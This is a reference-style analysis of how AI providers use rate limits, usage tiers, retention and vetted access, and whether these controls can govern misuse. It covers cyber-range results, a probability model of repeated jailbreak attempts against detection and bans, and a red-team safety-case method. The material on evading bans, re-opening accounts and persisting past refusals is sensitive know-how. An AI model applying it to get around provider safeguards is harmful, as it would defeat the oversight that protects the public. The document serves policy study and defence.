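# Rate limits, usage tiers and vetted access as governance of AI use

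## How access to AI models is sold

Rate limits, usage tiers and vetted access are controls that AI companies place on the use of their models. A rate limit caps the number of requests, or the amount of text, one customer can send in a given time. A usage tier is a group of customers, usually defined by how much they have paid, with its own limits. Vetted access means a company opens a model, or one of its capabilities, only to people and organisations it has checked. These controls work because most customers never hold a copy of the model. It stays on the company's computers, and customers pay to send it requests, an arrangement policy researchers call structured access.

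A model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training is the long computation that sets them. Inference is running the trained model to produce an answer, which happens with every request. The company that runs the model for others is the provider. It may be the model's developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a cloud platform, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Some developers publish the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models without a provider.

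Providers measure inference in tokens, the units of text in which a model reads and writes. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough rule of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token in English. Providers count the text that goes in (input tokens) separately from the text that the model generates (output tokens). Many current models also work through intermediate reasoning before they answer. These reasoning tokens do not appear in the answer, but OpenAI bills for them as output.

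### The path of a request

Suppose a small software company sells an app that summarises contracts, and a lawyer pastes in a contract of 3,000 words. The app sends the text to a model provider through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program make requests of another. It also sends an API key, a secret string that the software company obtained when it opened its account with the provider. The lawyer has no key and may not know which company's model the app uses.

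The provider uses the key to identify whose request this is. The account normally belongs to an organisation, which can divide it into smaller units, called "projects" at OpenAI and "workspaces" at Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, each request counts as usage for a particular organisation and project. The provider runs the model and returns the summary, along with some lines of technical data that the lawyer never sees. OpenAI's data includes a unique request ID, the organisation's name, the processing time in milliseconds and the remaining rate limit. Anthropic's *API overview* lists much the same data, plus a workspace ID.

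By the rough rule above, the contract comes to 4,000 input tokens and a 300-word summary to 400 output tokens. Suppose the model also uses 1,600 tokens of hidden reasoning, and that these count as output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the contract costs 3.2 cents to read and the output costs 8 cents to produce. The hidden reasoning accounts for 6.4 cents, more than half of the total.

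An OpenAI customer can look up its usage for the past calendar year by project, API key, user and model, with token counts down to the minute and spending shown separately. OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs* notes that if several apps share one key, the total may not show which of them sent a request, and that the dashboard does not add up usage across separate organisations. OpenAI's internal records may be fuller than what customers can see.

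By default, OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or the prevention of harm requires it. These logs may contain prompts, responses and results from automated classifiers. Approved customers can have their content excluded from them under an arrangement called zero data retention. OpenAI classes account details, billing information and usage statistics separately, as "system data". A provider may therefore know for a year or more that an organisation sent 40 million tokens on a particular day without knowing what they contained.

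Providers have become less willing to accept that gap. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that some serious risks show only when several interactions are viewed together, whereas the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers examined each one alone. Anthropic had already reached the same view and began to require 30 days' retention with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers in regulated industries found this difficult. Both companies have since designed systems that keep the content in storage the customer controls while software scans it for patterns of misuse. In OpenAI's version, its staff see the category and severity of an alert but not the text.

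The provider can also intervene while the request is under way. It can refuse the request by returning an error, or it can delay the response. OpenAI sometimes holds back a response that would otherwise appear piece by piece and releases it only if it passes further checks. The provider can also cut the customer off by revoking their API key, which stops working within seconds. OpenAI's published procedure for GPT-5 is more gradual. An organisation whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk first gets errors and a warning email, then loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days.

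OpenAI can block the lawyer without cutting off the whole software company if the app attaches a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code for the individual end user that need not contain a name or email address. OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that without them, the entire organisation may temporarily lose access because of suspicious activity. A block on an individual works only if the app stops that person from signing up again, which OpenAI leaves to the app.

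### Five routes to a model

Users can reach a model in four ways besides the contract app. These differ mainly in how many businesses are between the user and the model's weights.

| Route | Account that the provider sees | Who can refuse, slow or cut off the user |
|---|---|---|
| Chat subscription | The user's own, or an employer's | The provider |
| Direct API | The organisation that holds the key | The provider |
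| Cloud platform | A customer of the cloud company | The cloud company, the developer or both |
| Third-party app or router | The app's or router's | The app or router; the provider too, but for a single user only if it receives an identifier |
| Downloaded weights | None | Nobody, once the user has the file |

A chat subscription is the most direct way to sell access, because the user signs in to the provider's own product. API access is almost as direct when an organisation calls the API itself from software it writes for its own staff, although the provider then sees the organisation and not the employee using the software. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 through both channels, and through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms.

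On a cloud platform, control depends on who operates the service. Anthropic runs some services itself, including Claude on Microsoft Foundry and one of two versions on Google Cloud. The cloud provider runs others, including Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for renting models from several developers. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the developers of most models on Bedrock never receive customers' prompts; AWS may keep them to prevent abuse, or nobody keeps them. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were exceptions, and Bedrock blocked requests to them unless the customer agreed to share prompts and answers with Anthropic.

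Anthropic now applies this approach to a class of its strongest models. *Covered Models* sets a default of at least 30 days' data retention on every platform that offers them, including third-party clouds. Some eligible customers are temporarily exempt from retention, but Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all their traffic. A developer can therefore keep some control over how its model is used on another company's cloud if it makes that control a condition of offering the model there. The cloud platforms also have their own rules about customers, which are covered under identity checks.

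Apps and routers are intermediaries between a model's developer and the people who use it. A router takes requests from many customers and passes each one to a provider that serves the requested model. The router OpenRouter forwards a scrambled identifier for each end user when a provider requires one. If a customer doesn't supply identifiers for its users, they all appear to the provider as one user, and a block that one person triggers can affect everyone on the account.

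When someone runs downloaded weights, no provider controls an account or key, or keeps a log. A company that hosts an open-weight model can refuse or cut off users like other providers, but those users can move to another host or a private machine. European law has begun to recognise the difference. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans, among other things, AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images, and one of its recitals discusses what safeguards a provider should have. According to the recital, providers "retaining effective control", for instance through a platform or a web interface, might be expected to follow and report methods of misuse. The corrective measures expected after a safeguard fails may depend on how the provider released the system, for example as open source.

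### Training thresholds and the gap they leave

Laws on the most capable models mostly identify them by the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). Both state laws impose duties only on developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

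*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU threshold with a revoked US executive order and an emerging British code, and found that none of the three attaches an obligation to inference. That is right about the thresholds but a little too strong as a description of the law as a whole. A developer that passes California's threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model it deploys, including any general restrictions on use, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The EU's criteria for systemic risk also include the number of registered end-users and the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the Union (artificialintelligenceact.eu). These provisions cover the model's release, its failures and the size of its audience, but not how much inference any one customer buys or for what purpose.

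The omission matters more than it did when legislators first wrote these thresholds, because more computation at the time of use can now increase a model's capability. A user can have a model reason for longer, or generate many attempts at a problem and keep the best, with no further training. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses repeated sampling and longer reasoning. The second figure is a tenth of the EU threshold. Ansari did not measure these figures, and the trade-off surely varies from task to task, but the use of computation has shifted in the same direction. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about one unit of computation for training to four for inference, and predicts a further shift towards inference.

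A provider that bills by the token can roughly measure the computation used to run a model, which training thresholds don't count. Longer reasoning and repeated attempts both produce more output tokens, and the provider records these under a named account with a time and a price. It can also limit or cut off a customer's use, but it built these controls for its own purposes. OpenAI gives three reasons for its rate limits: preventing abuse, giving customers fair access, and managing the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is a flood of requests intended to overload the API. A paying customer who gets help with a cyberattack by sending requests at a modest pace doesn't cause that kind of problem.

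The rest of this reference examines whether controls built for billing, capacity and abuse can also serve public purposes, such as keeping a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it or giving an authority a reliable account of who uses powerful models and how much. Ansari's survey is somewhat encouraging, since 15 of the 20 mechanisms it rates for governing inference use technology that major providers already have in production. According to the survey, however, these mechanisms are ready only where the company serving the model cooperates and the user has low or moderate capabilities.

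## How rate limits and usage tiers work

Providers usually set rate limits in requests per minute and tokens per minute, and some add daily limits. The allowance refills over time, so a customer who reaches the limit can normally continue after a few seconds or minutes. A rate limit does not directly cap a customer's monthly bill.

Monthly spending ceilings can also stop a customer's requests. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes two, both in dollars: a "usage limit" that OpenAI assigns to each organisation, and a "spend limit" that the customer chooses, usually to avoid a surprise bill, and can raise or remove at any time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, customers have been able since July 2026 to make the spend limit a hard one that stops their traffic. Enforcement lags slightly, so a bill can still end up a little over the limit. Anthropic, by contrast, uses "spend limit" for the monthly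 ceiling that it imposes itself.

Prices also ration use, though they don't set a maximum. OpenAI charges 30% less per token if a customer will wait up to two hours for an answer and 40% less for up to eight hours, which gives customers a reason to keep work that isn't urgent out of busy periods. Customers who can't wait may pay in advance for reserved capacity, which stays available when demand peaks. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* describes capacity that is priced in dollars per minute and added to the customer's rate limits. For older models, OpenAI sells Scale Tier, which provides a set number of tokens per minute for at least 30 days. Ordinary rate limits don't guarantee capacity. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes its figures as the maximum a customer may use, with no guaranteed minimum.

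### How providers count and refuse requests

OpenAI applies several limits at once, and reaching any one of them blocks further requests. OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives the example of an account limited to 20 requests and 150,000 tokens per minute. Twenty requests of 100 tokens each would reach the request limit while using only 2,000 tokens. Limits also differ between models, and some models share a limit.

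The limits apply to organisations and projects, not individual users. In the earlier example of the contract app, all the lawyers draw on the software company's allowance. OpenAI leaves any limits on individual users to its customers. To guard against automated and high-volume misuse, it advises them to cap each user's usage per day, week or month, and to consider a hard stop or a manual review for anyone who exceeds the cap.

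Companies also count tokens differently. OpenAI estimates a request's size from its length in characters, compares that with the maximum answer length the customer has set, and counts the larger number. An app that sets a maximum of 10,000 tokens and receives 400 still uses 10,000 of its limit. Anthropic counts output as the model produces it and leaves out most input read from a cache, which stores text from earlier requests. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80% of them come from the cache. The same limit can therefore allow quite different amounts of work at the two companies.

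Customers with large, non-urgent jobs can send them to a batch queue, which has its own limit. OpenAI caps the total input tokens in the queue for each model. A job's tokens count toward that cap from submission until the job finishes. Batch jobs don't use up the per-minute allowance.

A customer under all of these limits can still get an error if its traffic grows too fast. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that once an organisation reaches 1 million input tokens a minute, it should increase its traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute takes about two and a half hours. Each minute, Anthropic lets an organisation exceed its highest recent usage by an amount that depends on the model, up to its ordinary rate limit.

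Anthropic enforces its ordinary limits with a "token bucket", in which tokens are units of permission rather than text. The bucket refills continuously up to a maximum, each request takes some tokens out, and Anthropic refuses requests when the bucket is empty. A limit of 60 requests a minute may work as one request a second, so a customer that sends all 60 at once can get errors despite staying within the stated limit.

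Most of these refusals produce the same error, 429, the standard web code for too many requests. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists more specific codes for a customer that has reached its assigned usage limit, reached its own spend limit or run out of prepaid credit. OpenAI returns a different error, 503, when its servers are overloaded. Anyone who wanted to use refusals as evidence about customers' behaviour would need the specific codes, because a count of 429 errors combines heavy users with customers who ran out of prepaid credit.

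The ramp rule and the separate queue are mainly meant to manage load, which is one of OpenAI's three reasons for having limits. Limits for each organisation also make access fairer, because they stop one customer from slowing the service for the rest.

### Thresholds for each tier

A post on OpenAI's community forum, *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, reproduces the company's earlier scheme of five paid tiers. Tier 1 required $5 in payments. Tier 2 required $50 and a wait of at least seven days after the first successful payment, and Tier 3 required $100 and the same wait. Tier 4 required $250 and a 14-day wait, and Tier 5 required $1,000 and a 30-day wait. Monthly usage limits ran from $100 at Tier 1 to $10,000 at Tier 5. In September 2025, the software developer Willison (2025) listed the same dollar thresholds in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*.

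OpenAI replaced the five tiers with three on 6 October 2026 and called them Build, Launch and Grow. An organisation now moves up automatically when its total credit purchases reach $5, $100 or $500, and the published table no longer includes any waiting periods. On those rules, a new organisation could buy $500 of credit on its first day and qualify for a monthly usage limit of $200,000. Under the scheme in the forum post, it would have paid twice as much and waited a month for a limit one-twentieth the size. (The post is undated, and OpenAI may have raised some of the old monthly limits before October.)

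Anthropic also had numbered tiers, with automatic advancement up to Tier 4. Its *Claude Platform release notes* record that on 26 June 2026 it consolidated them into Start, Build and Scale and raised limits across the API. Customers can no longer buy a higher tier directly. Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* explains that the company assigns tiers automatically, based on usage history and "account standing", and that no deposit or purchase moves a customer up. New organisations may begin in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which Anthropic describes as part of its efforts to prevent fraud and abuse. A customer can request higher limits once it uses half of its current allowance, and large customers can negotiate a Custom tier with no monthly cap.

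Google still has waiting periods. According to its *Rate limits* page, Tier 2 of the Gemini API requires $100 in payments and a three-day wait, and Tier 3 requires $1,000 and 30 days. In July 2025, Tier 2 required more than $250 in total spending. When Google cut the thresholds in March 2026, Stephen and Babar (2026) wrote in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that the change would make it easier for users with a strong payment history to get higher quotas.

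The table lists the current paid tiers, with request and token rates for OpenAI's Astra models and Claude Fable 5.2. Google shows customers their rates inside their accounts.

| Tier | How an organisation qualifies | Monthly ceiling | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | $5 in credit purchases | $500 | 5,000 | 1 million |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 in credit purchases | $5,000 | 10,000 | 4 million |
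| OpenAI Grow | $500 in credit purchases | $200,000 | 15,000 | 40 million |
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and account standing | $500 | 4,000 | 500,000 in, 100,000 out |
| Anthropic Build | Usage history and account standing | $1,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 million in, 300,000 out |
| Anthropic Scale | Usage history and account standing | $200,000 | 13,000 | 4 million in, 800,000 out |
| Google Tier 1 | Active billing account | $250 | Shown in account | Shown in account |
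| Google Tier 2 | $100 paid, 3 days | $2,000 | Shown in account | Shown in account |
| Google Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, 30 days | $20,000 to $100,000 or more | Shown in account | Shown in account |

Google also limits how fast some accounts can spend, to $10, $50 or $200 in any ten minutes depending on the tier. A Tier 1 customer spending at the full rate would reach its $250 monthly ceiling in a little over four hours.

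### From requests per minute to a month's use

A per-minute rate limit implies a daily ceiling 1,440 times as large. *Claude API Rate Limits Guide*, an unofficial website, lists the request limits for Claude Sonnet 4.6 under Anthropic's old scheme. Tier 1, which required a $5 credit purchase, allowed 50 requests a minute, or 72,000 a day. Tier 4, which required $400 in total spending, allowed 4,000 a minute, or 5.76 million a day. On Start, now the lowest standard tier, the same model gets 1,000 requests a minute, and several newer models get 4,000, the rate the highest tier had in May 2026.

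Most customers can't reach these daily totals because they hit another limit first. In the earlier contract app example, each contract uses 4,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens (including the hidden reasoning) and costs 11.2 cents on Claude Fable 5.2. On the Start tier, the app's limits work out as follows.

| Limit on the Start tier | Contracts it allows |
|---|---|
| 4,000 requests per minute | 5.76 million a day |
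| 500,000 input tokens per minute | 180,000 a day |
| 100,000 output tokens per minute | 72,000 a day |
| $500 per month | About 4,460 a month |

The output limit permits at most 50 contracts a minute, and at that rate the app would spend its monthly $500 in about an hour and a half. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the API then rejects further requests until the first day of the next month, unless the customer gets a higher limit sooner.

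The pattern is similar on the highest tiers. On the Scale tier, the same app could summarise 400 contracts a minute and would reach $200,000 in about three days. An OpenAI customer on the Grow tier could send 40 million input tokens a minute to GPT-6.1 Sol. At $2 per million tokens, the customer would spend $80 a minute on input alone and reach its monthly limit in less than 42 hours.

For work that continues through the month, the spending limit is stricter than the rate limit, which mostly restricts bursts of use. But spending is an imperfect measure of computation, because prices vary between models and keep falling. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens, so the same budget buys twenty times as much input on Luna as on GPT-6.1 Sol.

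### Limits follow the supply of computing capacity

Limits rose sharply between 2025 and 2026, and the companies attribute the increases mostly to hardware. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. The same day, it doubled how much subscribers on most paid plans could use its coding tool, Claude Code, in each five-hour period, and raised API limits for its Opus models. MindStudio, a software vendor, reported that input limits went from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute on Tier 1 and from 2 million to 10 million on Tier 4. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes that day's increases to the SpaceX agreement and other recent deals.

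Anthropic had been short of capacity because demand grew faster than it had planned for. MindStudio quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had prepared for tenfold annual growth and saw revenue and usage grow at an annualised rate of 80 times in the first quarter of 2026. Before the SpaceX deal, Anthropic had given Pro and Max subscribers lower Claude Code limits at peak hours, when the load on its machines was heavier. Subscribers could therefore do less on a busy afternoon than at night for the same monthly fee. The May announcement ended that reduction.

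In September 2025, OpenAI raised its limits for small API customers. Willison recorded that GPT-5's limit on Tier 1 went from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute, while the limit on Tier 5, the top tier, stayed at 40 million. The top tier's limit for OpenAI's main models is still 40 million, but the price of entry to that tier has halved.

OpenAI sells higher limits to subscribers. In spring 2026 its *Codex Pricing* listed a Pro plan, from $100 a month, with a choice of 5 or 20 times the limits of the cheaper Plus plan for Codex, its coding tool. Subscribers who use up their allowance can often buy credits and continue. OpenAI's *Beyond rate limits* describes how the company's engineers stopped treating access as a yes-or-no question and began to ask "how much is allowed, and from where?" Their software moves users with credits from the included allowance to paid credits within a single request,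 instead of stopping them at the limit.

This makes published limits a poor basis for rules about dangerous use. A regulation that imposed a duty on "customers above Tier 4" in May 2026 would have been meaningless by July, after Anthropic's reorganisation. A rule that specified a number instead would last longer, but ordinary customers would soon reach that number. Customers on Anthropic's lowest standard tier can now send Opus models 2 million input tokens a minute, which was the maximum on any standard tier before the May increase.

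### What a tier certifies

When a tier depends on payments, reaching it shows that an organisation has paid and, if time has passed, that the payments have not been reversed. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* uses the term "trust tier" for a standing based on a customer's usage and payment history. OpenAI's *What is prepaid billing* explains that if a customer disputes a payment or gets a refund, the company removes the same amount of credit from the account. Someone who pays with a stolen card may look like a good customer until the card's owner notices, which probably explains why OpenAI used to wait 7 to 30 days before granting higher limits, and why Google still waits. Payment history is reasonable evidence that a customer is solvent and unlikely to be committing payment fraud.

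A customer's spending isn't evidence of what it wants the model for. A criminal group that pays with its own money reaches OpenAI's Grow tier on the same terms as a hospital. The customer receives $500 of inference for the $500 it pays, so the payment isn't a fee either. Google's thresholds are even less related to how someone uses AI, because they count spending on all Google Cloud services. A company that has paid $1,000 for file storage over several months can qualify for Tier 3 without ever having sent a request to Gemini.

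Spending may be some evidence of how a customer will behave. An established customer has more to lose from a ban than a new one, particularly if it has built a product on the model, so it may take more care to follow the rules. This is plausible for large businesses with contracts, but less so for an account that reached its tier in an afternoon by paying $500, because a banned customer could try to do the same again. Waiting periods made that slower, so OpenAI gave up a modest safeguard when it dropped them, unless other checks have replaced them.

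Providers may also consider things they don't publish. In rare cases, Google can refuse an upgrade because of "other factors" it finds during review. Anthropic doesn't define "account standing" in its public documentation, and the term could include past violations of its usage policy. If so, an Anthropic tier would partly reflect behaviour as well as money, but outsiders can't tell how much.

The companies don't rely on spending to decide access when the purpose of use matters. OpenAI says that meeting a tier's threshold "doesn't grant access to every model". An organisation on the Grow tier still needs separate approval for OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity models and for GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to customers generally, but offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities, only to organisations that have passed one of its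 verification programmes. Those programmes include checks on who the customer is, which are not part of the usage tiers.

Ansari assesses the technology behind a control separately from the assurance it would give a government. Usage tiers do well on technology because they run automatically for every API customer at three of the largest providers and record payments that a company can verify. They don't show why a customer needs 40 million tokens a minute, so a government that wanted to know would have to get that information elsewhere.

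## Does limiting volume limit harm?

A provider that doesn't know why a customer wants 40 million tokens a minute can still cap the customer's use and hope to limit any harm. Whether this works depends on how much output the harm requires.

Some harms grow with the number of requests. A fraudster who wants a personalised message for every victim needs a separate answer for each. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, a message of 250 tokens (about 190 words) costs one cent. Ignoring input costs, a $500 monthly ceiling allows 50,000 such messages, and a $50 ceiling would allow 5,000. Searching thousands of computer systems for weaknesses also takes many requests, as does distillation, which trains one model on a large number of another's answers. A cap reduces these harms roughly in proportion. It does little against a fraudster who sends everyone the same text, because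 that takes only one answer.

Other harms may need only a few requests. Someone who lacks one step in making a weapon might learn it in a single conversation, and a cap low enough to prevent that would make the product useless. A cap can separate harmful customers from ordinary ones only if the harmful ones need more requests. The contract app described earlier can summarise 50 contracts a minute on Anthropic's Start tier, so a cap that stopped someone after 50 requests would also stop the app within a minute.

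### The price of two attacks

Hacking doesn't fit neatly into either group. An AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools) can need many hours and many requests to break into one company's network, but the attack can cost little.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest range in every completed run, without human help. AISI had not planted a route for them to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. One run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.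 The older GPT-6 Astra needed $429 and 42.6 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that these results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models, because AISI staff had disabled the cyber safeguards. The range also had no defenders responding to the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The $168 is best read as the price of the computation once every other obstacle is gone, which makes it a fair test of what a volume limit adds.

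Spending limits add very little protection against an attack that costs $168. That is less than the $250 in payments that OpenAI's old Tier 4 required, and about a third of the $500 a month that OpenAI now allows on Build, its lowest paid tier. An attacker who bought $168 of credit would qualify for the Launch tier, and one who paid for three such attacks would reach Grow, where the monthly ceiling would cover almost 1,200 more. Anthropic's $500 ceiling on the Start tier would hold a new customer to two attacks a month at this price until the company moved the customer to a higher tier, which would limit the number of victims but not protect the first two.

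Slowing the attacker down wouldn't achieve much either. The median run cost about 18 cents a minute, and at a tenth of that speed it would still finish in less than a week.

Anthropic's work on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, is a much more expensive example. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on the scheme in about 60 hours, at an estimated API cost of $100,000. One researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, gave occasional guidance, mostly on project management. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break, and the attack harmed no one because nobody had deployed HAWK.

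At the Start tier's spending ceiling of $500 a month, $100,000 of inference would take almost 17 years. Anthropic's parallel project on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, also cost about $100,000 and produced a billion output tokens. The tier's rate limit for Claude Fable 5.2, 100,000 output tokens a minute, would allow a billion in just under seven days, but the spending ceiling would stop the project after about two hours at that rate.

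A spending ceiling can therefore prevent a small account from doing costly original research. It protects less than one would infer from the HAWK figure, though, because once an attacker has paid to discover a flaw, anyone who learns of it could use it without paying for the research again.

The protection also shrinks as prices fall. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's costs for a range test of 100 million tokens: about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those are costs per test, whether or not the model succeeded. On an earlier, easier range called The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5, and open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones. AISI warns that its comparisons don't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in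 capability. If open models do, people will be able to run models with those capabilities on their own machines, where no provider's limit applies.

### Repeated attempts and the chance of a ban

Misuse often takes several tries, because the model refuses or makes a mistake. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.001, a single attempt almost never works, but there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts will. A rate limit determines how long those 1,000 attempts take, from 17 minutes at one a second to 100 days at ten a day, but it doesn't change the chance of success for an attacker patient enough to make them all.

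Now suppose the provider also detects each attempt with probability d and closes the account when it does. The series ends with the first attempt that succeeds or is detected. Each attempt has probability p + d − pd of ending the series, where subtracting pd avoids double-counting attempts that both succeed and are detected. The chance of succeeding before the ban is therefore p/(p + d − pd). With p at 0.001 and d at 0.01, this chance is about 9%, and the series lasts 91 attempts on average.

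Speed doesn't appear in this formula, so halving the rate limit leaves the attacker's chance of success before a ban at 9%. Doubling the detection rate to 2% lowers that chance to below 5%. The table gives the chance for other values.

| Chance of detection per attempt | Each attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time | Each succeeds 1% of the time | Each succeeds 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 91% | 99.8% |
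| 1% | 9% | 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 81% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2% | 46% |

When both probabilities are small, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding depends on their ratio. To hold that chance to about 10%, the provider must be roughly nine times as likely to detect an attempt as the attempt is to succeed, which may be achievable when success is rare. When an attempt works 30% of the time, a ban that follows the answer can't bring the chance below 30%, because the first try alone is that likely to succeed. Blocking the answer as well as closing the account would lower the chance further, from 46% to 23% in the table's bottom right cell.

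Speed does matter when a ban comes late, as it can under the seven-day deadline in OpenAI's procedure for GPT-5. If the attacker can keep trying for those seven days, with p at 0.001 and d at 0.01 as before, ten attempts a day raise the overall chance of success from 9% to about 15%, and one attempt a minute makes success practically certain. The errors that OpenAI returns in the meantime should make the actual chances lower. A rate limit is useful here because it gives the people or software that decide on bans more time to act, but without detection it only delays the attacker's success.

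An "attempt" can also involve many requests. The Last Ones has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, did so in 3 of 10 attempts. If 30% is its true rate, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. But the provider can examine every request in an attempt. Suppose an attempt takes 1,000 requests and each has a 0.1% chance of triggering an immediate ban. The provider would then catch 63% of full-length attempts before they finished, and the attacker's chance of ever succeeding would be about 15%. The provider therefore has many chances to stop a long attack, but only one to catch a harm that needs a single answer.

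All of these calculations assume that attempts are independent, and in practice they often aren't. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals. If each try independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten tries would succeed 59% of the time. But 8.5% is an average over different requests. If the model always answers a few of them and always refuses the rest, an attacker who picks one at random and repeats it has an 8.5% chance of success, however many times they ask.

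The assumption also fails when attackers learn. One who finds a universal jailbreak, a method that works on almost any question, may go from a tiny chance of success to near certainty on every later request. Providers also adapt. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it assesses as higher risk and uses more context when monitoring them, so an early clumsy attempt can make later ones less likely to succeed and easier to detect. Detection errors may also repeat, since a classifier that misses one harmful request will probably miss others like it. A provider therefore can't safely assume from an average detection rate in testing that enough requests will eventually expose every attacker.

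The formula also treats a ban as final. That holds for one account, but someone who can open another starts the series again.

### Safety cases that count bans

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that its model lacks the dangerous capability, or that its safeguards keep people from using that capability. Results like Zero Energy make the first argument very hard to defend for hacking, so developers of the strongest models have to show that their safeguards work.

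Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a hypothetical developer might do that, treating bans as lost time. Experts first write a set of harmful requests. A red team, people whom the developer pays to defeat its safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to those requests. The developer plots how many requests each member gets answered against the hours spent.

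In the main test, the developer tells red team members when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score, because actual bans would keep interrupting their work. The amount of time comes from a separate "ban evaluation", in which another team tries to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. A ban barely affects a project that lasts for weeks if the attacker can return in ten minutes, but a few bans may exhaust the attacker's patience if returning takes a month each time. The value of a ban depends heavily on how well the provider checks its customers' identities.

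The developer then converts time into risk. In the notation of Clymer and colleagues, Q is the number of harmful requests that a novice makes per day with an unprotected model, and E(r) is the total time spent evading safeguards to get r answers. Getting r answers takes the novice r/Q days with the unprotected model and r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards. The chance of success with r answers is the same either way, but fewer people will persist long enough to get them when safeguards are in place.

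Suppose, for illustration, that ten people a year attempt a serious attack, and each needs 90 answers from an AI model. Anyone who gets all 90 has a 20% chance of succeeding. Without safeguards, getting them takes 30 days at three answers a day. If half of the ten would persist that long, the expected number of successful attacks is one a year. If safeguards and bans add 60 days, and only one person in ten would persist for the full 90, the expected number falls to 0.2 a year. The full risk model averages over every length of time that people might persist, multiplies by the expected damage, and subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI model.

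In the paper's hypothetical, the developer's experts think a novice could use at most three answers a day and would spend the rest of the time on other parts of the project. A rate limit above that level, which includes every limit on the paid tiers, would not slow a novice who already had a working jailbreak, though it might slow the search for one.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It covers novices with less than $30,000, which would exclude anyone able to repeat the HAWK project but not someone with $168. It also assumes that large-scale harm takes at least two weeks of effort and that the developer has a month to respond when safeguards weaken. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, the risk crossed the developer's threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared.

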